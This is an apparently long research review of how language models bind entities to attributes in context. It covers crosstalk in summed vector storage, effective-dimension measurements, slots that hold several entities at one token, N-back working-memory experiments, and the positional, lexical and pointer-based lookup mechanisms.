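### Later marks lie closer together

A model cannot space its marks to suit the length of the list, because later tokens cannot affect the states at earlier ones. The state at "Ann" is the same whether two pairs follow or sixty. The state at the end of the question could adjust, since the model has read the whole list by then, but Zhou found no sign that it does. Removing the later facts from an eight-fact list left the direction from the first fact's state to any remaining fact's state almost unchanged, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

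Each new fact therefore has to be placed beyond the ones before it. In lists of up to eight facts, Zhou found that the average states for first, second, third and so on formed a chain, with smaller gaps between later positions. The chain takes up few dimensions. For lists of four, a three-dimensional subspace estimated from other contexts contained 69% of the squared length of the changes between questions in Qwen and 52% in Llama, but only 33% in Gemma. A random subspace of the same size would contain about 0.1%.

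Zhou derives what this spacing should do to accuracy under simple assumptions. The state for a question equals the ideal state for that place in the list plus random Gaussian noise of size σ in each direction, and the model reads whichever fact's ideal state is nearest. Let d be the distance from the right fact's ideal state to its closest neighbour, n the number of facts, and Q(x) the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The probability of reading the right fact then lies between

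1 − (n − 1) × Q(d / 2σ) and 1 − Q(d / 2σ)

Noise causes an error when it moves the state more than halfway to another fact, which is why the bounds use d/2. With eight facts and d equal to 4σ, the probability of a correct answer is between 84% and 98%. If d falls to 2σ, the probability is at most 84%, and the lower bound is negative, so it gives no information.

Across 54 list positions in the three models, a position's distance to its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the within-model variance in how often an added vector redirected the answer to that position. Redirection worked best towards the first fact, succeeding 82% to 95% of the time in Qwen. It worked less well towards the middle of the list and, in most lists, slightly better again towards the end.

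The success rate for redirecting answers does not measure ordinary recall. When Zhou inserted the state that the right question would have produced, the models gave the intended answer 92% to 97% of the time on four-fact lists. With four facts, crowding makes it harder to steer between the marks but causes few mistakes. Zhou's longest lists had eight facts, so the data do not show whether the gaps keep shrinking on lists of 30 or 60 pairs.

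## Crosstalk between binding vectors

The error rate from crowded binding vectors should depend on where a model stores its entity-attribute pairs. It could add all the pairs into one vector and extract the right one when asked. Or it could leave each pair at its own token, as Feng and Steinhardt propose, and use the binding vectors only to choose between tokens. With 20 pairs and few usable dimensions, a model that added the pairs together would be wrong most of the time, while one that kept them at separate tokens could almost always be right.

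### All pairs added into one vector

Researchers worked out the mathematics of summed storage long before transformers, for methods now called vector symbolic architectures. These methods represent each symbol as a long random vector and build larger structures by multiplying and adding the vectors. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) describes binding two items with circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) covers this method and several others with a single theory. One of the others binds two vectors by multiplying them element by element, which makes the source of crosstalk easy to see.

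Let d be the number of dimensions. Suppose each name is a random list of d values, all +1 or −1, and each food is a random list of d values, all +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every food vector has length 1. A system could then store and query "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam" as follows:

1. Multiply the vector for Ann by the vector for pie, element by element. The product looks like a new random vector and resembles neither.
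2. Do the same for Joe and jam, and for every other pair.
3. Add the n products into one vector.
4. To find Ann's food, multiply the sum by the vector for Ann again. Since +1 and −1 both square to 1, Ann cancels out of her own pair and leaves pie. Every other pair is still scrambled.
5. Take the dot product of the result with each candidate food and answer with the highest.

The pie vector's dot product with itself is 1, which is the signal. Each of the other n − 1 pairs adds noise, called crosstalk, which is a sum of d random terms, each +1/d or −1/d. This sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of d × 1/d² = 1/d. The variances of independent terms add, so the noise in the right answer's score has a standard deviation of √((n − 1)/d). A wrong food scores 0 on average, with a noise standard deviation of √(n/d).

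Plate's vectors have normally distributed entries, which makes the noise slightly larger, √((n + 1)/d) for a stored item. He also points out that the randomness comes only from the choice of vectors. Once the vectors are fixed, a system always gives the same answer to the same question about the same list.

In this scheme, the name vectors are independent, so when the question is about Ann, jam is no more likely to be wrongly chosen than a food that nobody in the list loves. If the vectors for Ann and Joe instead agreed on 75% of their entries, jam would score 0.5 rather than 0.

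### How many pairs fit

Frady and colleagues calculate how often the right answer has the highest score. With m candidate answers, the probability is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) × Φ(h + s)^(m − 1) dh, where s = √(d/n)

Here φ is the density of a standard normal variable, and Φ is the probability that such a variable falls below a given value. The gap between the right score and the average wrong score, in standard deviations of the noise, is s. The integral averages the probability that all m − 1 wrong answers score lower than the right one over every value of the noise on the right answer.

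For low error rates, they simplify this to a formula that gives the number of pairs directly. If ε is the error rate that one can accept, then

n ≈ d / (4 × ln((m − 1)/(2ε)))

Capacity grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At an error rate of 1%, each pair needs about 28 dimensions with 25 candidates and about 38 with 250.

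Plate used a stricter test, in which the system must decide for every candidate whether the sum contains it, without a single mistake. With 64 dimensions, 3 stored items and 100 candidates, it succeeds 68% of the time. From numerical solutions for 2 to 14 items, he fitted

d = 3.16 × (n − 0.25) × ln(m/q³)

where q is the chance of at least one mistake. Storing 10 items out of 1,000 with q at 1% takes about 640 dimensions. The corresponding fit for bound pairs is d = 4.5 × (n + 0.7) × ln(m/(30q⁴)), which gives about 1,060. Part of the extra cost comes from the test, since Plate's system has to try every combination of two items to find out which pairs it holds. A model that has to answer only one question about Ann has an easier task.

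Other work supports a roughly linear relation between a vector's dimensions and the number of items it can hold. In simulations, *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) found conservative limits of 25, 50 and 100 summed items for vectors of 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, or about ten dimensions per item. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) proved bounds on the number of dimensions that four such architectures need for tasks like testing whether a set contains a symbol.

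The theory has conditions that a trained language model may not meet. Frady and colleagues assume that the entries of the vectors are independent. Plate notes that his memory scheme still works if the vectors resemble each other or if an item appears in more than one pair, but errors become more likely. However, a trained model might read the sum better than a plain dot product does. Frady and colleagues show that the best linear readout can remove much of the crosstalk, but only while the number of pairs times the number of candidates is not much larger than d. For 20 pairs and 25 candidates, that product is 500, well below 4,096 but far above 33.

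### Why the effective dimension matters

The d in these formulas need not be the width of the residual stream. A model may keep 4,096 numbers at each token, but if its vectors differ along only a few directions, the remaining dimensions do nothing to keep them apart. The effective dimension is an estimate of how many directions the vectors really use. Ravulapalli and Chadha estimate it with the participation ratio:

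effective dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are those along the directions that principal component analysis finds in the data. If 33 directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 33. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a second has 10%, the ratio is about 1.2, so a few dominant directions can make the ratio very small.

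Ravulapalli and Chadha report a median of about 33 dimensions for recent models. For 20 pairs and a signal of 1, the crosstalk noise is √(19/4096), or about 0.07, if the pairs use all 4,096 dimensions, and √(19/33), or about 0.76, if they use only 33. The table gives the recall that Frady and colleagues' integral predicts with 25 candidate answers. The integral assumes that n is large, so the figure for five pairs and 33 dimensions is slightly too low.

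| Pairs in the sum | 33 dimensions | 256 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 46% | over 99% | 100% |
| 20 | 28% | 93% | 100% |
| 40 | 18% | 70% | 100% |

Recall is 0.52, halfway between perfect recall and the 0.04 chance level, when s is about 2. Since s is √(d/n), this happens at n = d/4. Summed storage would therefore give a K50 of about 1,000 with 4,096 dimensions and about 8 with 33 dimensions. The K50 of 38.1 that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured for OPT-1.3B would correspond to about 150 dimensions.

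Counting information leads to the same conclusion. Specifying one of 25 answers takes 4.6 bits, so 20 pairs take 93 bits. Frady and colleagues find that with 27 symbols, summed storage can hold at most about 0.4 bits per dimension. At that rate, 4,096 dimensions can hold about 1,600 bits, but 33 dimensions can hold only about 13 bits.

The predicted decline is also gradual. Fitting the logistic function from the recall curves to the 33-dimension column gives a slope of roughly 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the rows used. Summed storage is thus compatible with the steeper of Ravulapalli and Chadha's curves, although many other mechanisms would also produce a smooth decline.

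### One pair at each token

Crosstalk works differently if the model never adds the pairs together. If "pie" and "jam" each carry their own binding vector, as in Feng and Steinhardt's account, an attention head can compare Ann's binding vector with the one on each food. The foods do not mix at this stage, so any confusion comes from similarity between the binding vectors.

Suppose the marks are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The right mark's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with each wrong mark is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1/d). Unlike the noise in summed storage, this standard deviation does not grow with the number of pairs, n. A longer list only makes it more likely that one of the wrong marks scores high by chance. With 20 pairs and 33 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.17 and the highest of the 19 wrong marks' scores is about 0.32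 on average. With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.03.

The right mark scores highest in both cases. Two different unit vectors always have a dot product below 1, so if the head picks the highest score, overlap between the marks can't cause an error by itself. It can only narrow the gap between the right score and the wrong ones, so that other noise can close it. At 33 dimensions, the chance that any of the 19 wrong marks scores above 0.5 is at most about 4%.

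Capacity also grows much faster with the number of dimensions than it does in a summed memory, where doubling the dimensions only doubles the number of pairs the memory can hold. With 33 dimensions, it takes several hundred random marks before there is an even chance that one of them overlaps with Ann's by more than 0.5. With 66, it takes tens of thousands.

The softmax gives every token some weight, not just the one with the highest score. Suppose the head multiplies each of these dot products by 5 and attends only to the 20 foods. The right food then gets about 84% of the weight with 33 dimensions and only about 89% with 4,096. Most of the weight the right food loses goes to the other 19 tokens simply because they are there, which is attention dilution rather than crosstalk.

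Some interference remains within each token, since its state contains a word and a mark and either could be mistaken for the other. But this interference does not increase with load, because a token with one pair's attribute has the same contents whether the list has two pairs or sixty. Frady and colleagues similarly treat storage of a single item as a special case, because there is no crosstalk and errors arise only if two symbols happen to have the same vector.

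The number of pairs a model can handle therefore depends on the storage layout at least as much as on the effective dimension. With 33 dimensions and 20 pairs, summed storage would answer about 28% of questions correctly, while separate tokens with random marks would rarely lead to mistakes. A transformer could use both layouts, and there is evidence that some tokens hold several items at once.

Real marks are also not random, and in Zhou's measurements the later ones lie closer together. If neighbouring marks have a dot product of 0.9, the gap between the right score and the next highest is 0.1, however many dimensions the full set occupies. So for separate tokens, the distance between the closest marks is more informative than the effective dimension, which is roughly an average over all the marks.

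### The geometry measured in 29 models

Ravulapalli and Chadha took the residual vector at each entity in the list and computed the effective dimension of these vectors. They also computed the mean squared cosine between pairs of them, which they call interference. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and squaring it removes the sign.

They divided the models by training recipe. The older group, trained with recipes from before 2023, includes GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia, and the modern group includes Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo. The table gives the median of each group. The interval and p-value account for models from the same family not being independent samples.

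| Quantity | Older recipes | Modern recipes | 95% interval for the difference | Family-level p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold k* | 3 | 16 | +10 to +13 | 0.012 |
| Effective dimension | 24.86 | 33.23 | −0.003 to +11.77 | 0.114 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.388 | 0.183 | −0.629 to +0.013 | 0.038 |
| k* per effective dimension | 0.134 | 0.462 | +0.279 to +0.473 | 0.010 |

This seems at first to support crosstalk. Modern models spread their entity vectors over more directions, the vectors overlap less, and recall holds up on longer lists. Across the 29 models, k* rises with effective dimension (correlation 0.64) and falls with mean squared cosine (−0.52). Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest, as a simple explanation, that older recipes put the entities on directions that overlap more.

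The researchers also explain why this evidence is weak. The 29 models come from only ten families, with about six models each from Pythia and OLMo. When the researchers allow for this, the intervals for effective dimension and mean squared cosine both include zero, although the p-value for the mean squared cosine comparison is 0.038. The last row of the table has a clear difference, but k* is part of the ratio, so it can't serve as independent evidence about what determines k*. A difference between recipes also doesn't show whether geometry predicts capacity within a family, which would be a better test.

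The difference is also larger than summed storage predicts. Capacity in summed storage is proportional to the number of dimensions, so going from 25 to 33 should raise it by about a third, but the median k* is more than five times higher. Some other difference between the groups, such as the data, the architecture or the distance between marks, would have to account for most of the gap.

The two geometric measures are also hard to reconcile. Randomly oriented vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, which would be 0.04 for 25 dimensions and 0.03 for 33. The measured values are about ten and six times higher, respectively. A component shared by all the vectors could explain this, because it would raise every cosine without adding to the variance that the participation ratio depends on.

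### What the measurements leave out

In an appendix, Ravulapalli and Chadha describe three ways that measurements like these can be misleading, all of which affect the comparison with crosstalk.

Position confounds measurements on raw binding vectors, because the first entity is always in the first slot of the list, the second in the second, and so on. When the researchers averaged the vectors for each slot over many trials, these averages accounted for 98.1% to 99.9% of the variance of the raw vectors in seven of the eight models, and 23% in the other, OLMo-2. The raw vectors have an effective dimension of at most 1.03 and a mean squared cosine between 0.84 and 1.00, so these measurements mostly describe where an entity is in the list. After the researchers subtracted the average for each slot, the mean squared cosine fell to between 0.006 and 0.009 in all eight models.

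This correction greatly reduces the predicted crosstalk. If overlaps are as often negative as positive, the noise in a sum of n pairs is about √((n − 1) × mean squared cosine). With 20 pairs, the medians for the older and modern recipes, 0.388 and 0.183, give noise of 2.7 and 1.9, which would overwhelm a signal of 1. The corrected values give noise of 0.34 to 0.41, and recall with 25 candidates would then be roughly 64% to 80%. The two medians match neither the raw range nor the corrected one.

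The correction, which subtracts each slot's average, may also remove the binding vectors that a test of crosstalk needs to compare. Feng and Steinhardt obtained their binding vectors from averages of this kind, so each slot's average probably contains its binding vector, along with anything else that depends on the slot, such as the token's position in the text. Mostly the identity of the word remains after the subtraction. The corrected overlap of less than 0.01 is therefore good evidence that the models keep different names apart, but little evidence about whether they keep the binding vectors for the fifth and sixth pairs apart.

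Extremely large activations in a few coordinates also complicate estimates of effective dimension. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate holds 54% of the variance left after removing position, and the participation ratio gives an effective dimension of 1.3. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raises the estimate to 35.3. With this rescaling, the effective dimension increases with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 12.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 81.1 at 14 billion. An effective dimension of 33 therefore depends partly on how a few coordinates are treated, and the predictions of summed storage depend directly on that number.

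Training strengthens both distortions. Across Pythia-1.4B's training checkpoints, the share of variance that depends on position rises from 0.15 to 0.99, and the share in the largest coordinate rises from 0.001 to 0.17. Without rescaling, the participation ratio falls during training, so the entity vectors seem to occupy fewer dimensions. With the correction, the number of dimensions they occupy rises and then levels off.

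The last problem is that the researchers measured the vector at the entity, which comes before its obligation, so the vector can't carry information about the obligation. Ravulapalli and Chadha confirmed this with classifiers that try to identify a word from the vector after the average for each slot is removed. In four models, the classifiers identified the entity every time but the obligation only 1.7% to 5.4% of the time, where chance is 4%. The effective dimension and the mean squared cosine therefore describe how a model represents entities, not entity-obligation pairs. Crosstalk in a sum of pairs would have to occur at a later token.

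The script that computed the effective dimensions for the comparison of recipes is lost, so Ravulapalli and Chadha cannot check which token those numbers came from. They recommend measuring again at the end of the question, where classifiers identified the obligation 51% to 86% of the time in five models. They also found that once the entity's place in the list is known, the overlap of the entity vectors adds almost nothing to predicting which individual questions a model gets wrong.

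## Several items held at one token

Summed storage requires at least one token whose state contains several pairs. An entity's own token can't do this because it comes before the attribute, but later tokens can. The full stop after "Joe loves jam" could still hold information about Ann, and the last token of the question could collect information from the whole list.

### A slot for the current entity and one for the previous entity

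Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program looked for such mixtures in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each prompt described eight characters in turn, each with a trait. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the four full stops in each description, which gave 32 vectors per prompt, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict the characters' traits from these vectors.

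An ordinary linear probe learns one direction for each trait, so it would fail if the model encoded "the current character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" in different directions. The probe in this study instead learned several complete sets of directions for the same traits, called slots, and a rule that assigns a slot to each character at each token. Extra slots improve the score only if the model encodes a trait differently depending on which character has it.

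| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 7 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

These scores look low because the probe has to identify the traits of every character introduced so far, not just the latest one. Over eight descriptions, there are 36 pairs of a description and a character introduced so far. If each pair counts equally, a probe that perfectly read only the current character would score 22%, and one that perfectly read the current and previous characters would score 42%. The large gain from the second slot is about what one would expect if the model kept those two characters and little else.

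The routing rule assigned one slot to the current character and another to the previous one, and the two slots used largely orthogonal directions. Traits of characters further back were much harder to read, except those of the first character, which left a weaker trace at all later tokens. Training a separate probe for every combination of token and character gave the same pattern, so it doesn't come from the way the slots share data.

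The other slots vary more between models. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, Qwen3-32B had a slot for characters that the same speaker had described earlier, but Llama's slots were arranged differently, and Qwen3-0.6B had only the two main slots.

This result is mixed evidence for crosstalk. One token holds information about more than one entity, but summed storage would add every pair at equal strength. Here the older entities fade within a step or two, and the two strong ones are stored in nearly perpendicular directions, so reading one should pick up very little of the other.

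### Which questions use the previous-entity slot

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested each slot by swapping or altering activations. Their prompts listed six characters, usually Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine in that order, and gave each a trait, such as tall for Alice and cool for Bob.

In the first list, the answer to "Who came after Alice?" is Bob. The researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. This moved the answer towards David. Both sentences had the same wording in the two lists, but the activations at their tokens held a different record of who came before. The effect was stronger when they copied key vectors than when they copied value vectors (the contents that a head passes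 on), which suggests that the model finds Bob by searching for a token marked "the previous character was Alice".

The slot also helps the model compare neighbours. In 200 trials, the researchers asked the model whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. At the token "cool" in Bob's sentence, they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and removed the one for "the previous character is tall". This made the model more likely to say that neighbours had opposite traits, and the opposite change made it less likely. These edits worked only at the input to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and not on the key and value vectors. The comparison therefore seems to happen at the "cool" token, where both traits are present.

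Questions about a single character gave a different result. The researchers asked whether the list included anyone tall, and copied in activations from a list where Alice was tall. Changing the activations at Alice's own tokens moved the answer to yes, but changing the copy of her trait at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect. Likewise, when the model had to complete "The tall character is named", only the tokens in the character's own sentence mattered. The model did not use Bob's tokens to answer either question, although a probe could have answered both from them.

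*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the token that produces the answer could attend to the words around an entity but not to the entity itself. The model then mostly produced wrong names or no name at all. Words describing the entity could sometimes supply its name, but only if they were closely associated with it.

Looking up Ann's food is the same kind of question as looking up the tall character's name. Changing the contents of the previous-entity slot did not change the answers, so that slot is an unlikely source of errors in binding tasks. However, when the researchers altered the slot more strongly, the model reported Bob's own trait as "unknown", which suggests interference between slots. They describe this as an informal check, and they made the change in every layer, so it may have damaged the state in other ways.

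### Two bindings on one word

The researchers then tried to force a model to put two bindings on the same token. They used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" has to be linked to Alice as the thing she prepares and to Bob as the thing he consumes. Because information can't flow back to "Alice" or "Bob", these links have to form at "food" or later. The model then completed a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "food".

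The test had 100 versions of the text, with four questions about each. Guessing between the two objects gives 50%. A model that stored only one binding at each object could reach 75%, because it would answer half the questions correctly and guess on the rest (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). So only a score well above 75% is good evidence that a model kept both bindings.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and within each family the more capable model did better. These scores leave out replies that named neither object, which made up as much as 21% of some models' answers.

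Two control conditions used the same facts. In one, each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models were then almost perfect, so the failures don't come from the number of facts or from the repeated names. In the other, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can then store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob", and scores were also much higher.

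The results fit crosstalk between two bindings at one token, but they would look the same if the second binding had overwritten the first, or if the model had misread an unusual sentence structure and never linked Alice to the food. The test measures only answers, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had intended to examine the activations, but the open models they could examine failed the task.

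A correct answer also doesn't show which method the model used. It might keep a separate vector for each combination of person and verb, or use something like the two slots. It might also store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop, so that neither token has to hold both. Reasoning models can also rewrite the text as separate sentences before answering.

In an ordinary binding list, each attribute belongs to one entity and has its own token, so this difficulty doesn't arise. The example of Ann's pie and Joe's jam is closer to the control condition with separate sentences, where most models handled four facts almost perfectly.

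### Interference in working-memory tests

The last token of the text could also hold several items at once. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models gather the relevant information there, once the question is clear, instead of updating a running record of each entity as they read. If they gather irrelevant items too, those could corrupt the answer.

Xiong, Ji-An and their co-authors gave language models tests of working memory, which in people means holding a few items in mind while using them. Performance fell as the number of items grew. Errors were biased towards recent items and influenced by the statistics of the stimuli, as human errors are. The researchers conclude that the models encode several items in entangled representations, rather than simply copying the relevant item from the context, and that recall depends on suppressing the irrelevant items.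 Suppressing information about the content of the stimuli improved performance.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, repeated this intervention and examined one of the tasks, N-back, in more detail. A model reads a series of letters and has to decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the series "r, k, t, r" with N = 2, the model should compare the last letter with "k" and find no match. The first "r" is a lure, a matching letter at a nearby but wrong distance.

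Gong tested 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved examples and a series of 24 letters with the correct answers so far. The score, d′, is the distance between a model's average responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread, with 0 being chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. With no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to about 90%, 68% and 60% correct. At N = 2, the models wrongly answered "match" for a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

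Poor scores might instead mean that a model has misunderstood the task. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), found that weaker models differed from stronger ones in retrieval and in how well they understood the task and kept to it. Gong checked which value of N best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting N differed from the instructed N in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or more.

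Gong also trained small transformers on N-back from scratch, and the results help explain why Xiong and colleagues' two-layer model could solve such tasks. A model with one attention layer did worse as N grew, because its output is a weighted average of letters, and an average with fixed weights cannot show whether two letters are equal. With a second layer, the model can first copy the letter from N places back into the current token and then compare the two. The two-layer models had a d′ of at least 4.5 at every N, as long as their position encoding could pick out an exact distance. The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, which is deep enough to make this comparison.

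### Finding the right letter and still answering wrongly

An earlier paper by Gong and Hantao Zhang, *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), proposed that attention was the bottleneck. If a head cannot concentrate on the letter N places back, some of its weight goes to neighbouring letters, which combines elements of position confusion and attention dilution. In the rival account, which is closer to crosstalk, attention finds the right letter but other letters corrupt the decision.

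Gong identified the five attention heads that mattered most for the task in each model and recorded where they attended when the model missed a true match. The heads attended somewhere other than the match in a median of only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In the other misses, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right answer and later layers lost it.

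This is weaker evidence against imprecise attention than it may seem. Gong counts the target as located if it receives at least as much attention as each of its two neighbours, which can happen even when most of the attention is elsewhere. The medians also don't show a difference between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, the heads attended elsewhere in 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five Gong examined may be less representative in those models.

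When a model wrongly accepted a lure as a match, its attention was on the wrong line in 91% to 96% of cases. Gong argues that the heads search for the current letter wherever it occurred, so they should attend to that line, and that the error is accepting the lure afterwards. A probe of the model's activations supports this. At N = 2, it separated true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's answers did so only slightly better than chance. The activations therefore contained the distance to the matching letter, but the model made little use of it, just as Qwen3-32B did not use its previous-entity slot to look up facts.

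### Blurring the other letters

Gong then changed the models' activations in several ways. The table gives the median change in d′ over 43 combinations of model and N, from N = 2 to N = 4.

| Change | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
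| Remove half of the letter information from every earlier line except the target's | +0.60 |
| Do the same with random directions | −0.03 |

Gong estimated the 19 directions that distinguish the 20 possible letters and shrank each line's component along them at every layer. This weakens the information about which letter a line contains, but not about where the line is. At N = 2 and 3, the median rate of false matches fell from 23% to 9%, and the rate of correct matches barely changed.

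The method used by Xiong and colleagues removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers. In Gong's replication, it raised d′ by a median of only 0.11, with the largest gains in the weakest models. The gains from Gong's own intervention, blurring, instead increased with model size. In Qwen2.5-14B, blurring raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3.

Gong explains the results with a formula much like the one for summed storage:

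d′ = (S + β) / √(D² + Z²)

Here S is how far apart the target alone would put matches and non-matches, β is the average shift the other letters cause (negative when lures make non-matches look like matches), D is the spread the other letters add, and Z is all other noise. Removing half of the other letters' content halves both β and D. If S is 3, β is −1, and D and Z are both 1, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2. Removing all of the content would raise d′ to 3, so the formula predicts that complete removal works best. In the experiments, complete removal helped less than half removal (+0.46), which Gong's model does not explain.

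Sharpening a few heads changes only what those heads contribute, while blurring affects the other letters' content everywhere. But blurring also makes the task easier, because once every letter except the target is faint, a model can answer "match" whenever it finds a clear copy of the current letter, without working out how far back that copy is. Blurring also makes lures harder for the heads to find, because Gong alters the activations before the heads compare letters. The improvement shows that the other letters cause errors, but some of the improvement could come from better selection of the target, which we would also expect if the model were confusing positions.

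### How N-back differs from looking up a pair

In N-back, the load N is how far back the model must look. Gong's series always has 24 letters, so the context contains as many letters at N = 6 as at N = 1. Noise from summed storage grows with the number of stored pairs, so it would not by itself explain a decline with N. Adding pairs to a list of people and foods does add items, so recall there could fall for a different reason.

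A question like "What does Ann love?" contains a name that occurs once in the list, so a model can search for it directly. N-back gives only a distance, and the current letter may occur at several places, so searching for that letter can lead the model to lures. N-back also requires the model to decide whether two letters match, whereas a lookup only requires it to copy what it found.

Repeating Gong's intervention on a binding list by blurring every food except "pie" would leave only one readable answer, so a model could give the right food without linking it to its owner. A more informative version would blur only some of the other foods, leaving the model at least two to choose between, and test whether recall improved by more than the shorter list of candidates would explain.

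## Finding the answer by place, by name or by direct pointer

A model that has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" could answer "What does Ann love?" in at least three ways. It could work out that Ann is in the second clause and return the food from that clause. It could look for the food token whose internal state contains a copy of the name "Ann". Or it could follow a pointer directly to the token "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They found that language models combine all three, in proportions that depend on where the answer is in the list.

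The three methods would also fail in different ways. A model that searches by place tends to confuse nearby positions, so its wrong answers should come from neighbouring clauses. A model that searches by name should not favour neighbouring clauses, and is more likely to go wrong if another name in the list resembles Ann's. Most earlier studies favoured the positional account, but the clearest evidence for it came from lists of two or three pairs.

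### Pointers to an earlier token

All three mechanisms rely on a pattern that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as a mark for "second", to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is an address, and it sits in the residual stream alongside a payload, the content the model may need later. The copy at the later token is a pointer. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query vector, which matches the key vector made from the address, and the head then copies the payload to the later token.

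Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model would learn this. It processes a text before any questions appear, so it cannot prepare every possible answer. But it can store information at the token where it arises, along with an address, and retrieve it once a question shows what is needed.

The researchers tested the idea on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story has the characters and containers in the opposite order and uses new drinks, and its right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the second story into the first, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

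Copying the state from any layer after 56 changed the answer to tea, as expected if the model had already retrieved the drink. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both questions. In those layers, the state must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

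The model also does an earlier lookback. In layers 20 to 34, the character and container tokens hold marks for their order in the story. By layers 33 to 38, each drink token holds copies of its character's and container's marks, along with a mark for its own place. The model uses the character and container in the question to find the right drink's place, then uses that place to fetch the drink.

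These experiments explain how a model answers correctly when a story has two groups of items, and the researchers used only stories that the model got right. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's paper, lists other limits. The experiments use one binding task, every story has two groups of three items, and the question always asks for the last item in a group. With only two groups, each is either first or last, so the experiments could not show what happens with groups in the middle.

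### One swap that separates the three mechanisms

In an ordinary list, place, name and direct pointer all lead to the same answer, so a correct answer does not reveal which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which the three lead to different answers after a single interchange intervention. Their example has four entity groups:

| Place | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
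|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copy the state at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the run on the original prompt. The model still has the original list to read, but what it uses to search that list now comes from the question about Ann. There are four possible results:

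- If the copied state holds a place, it is "second", because Ann is second in the counterfactual list. The second food in the original list is jam.
- If it holds a name, the name is "Ann". In the original list, Ann loves ale.
- If it holds a direct pointer, the pointer leads to "pie", which is also in the original list, so the model answers pie.
- If it holds nothing that the model uses to find the answer, the model still answers tea.

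The swap has to happen after the last token has gathered the binding information but before it holds the answer, since a later swap would copy "pie" across. For each model, the researchers made the swap at the last layer before the token holds the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the last token gathers the binding information in layers 16 to 18.

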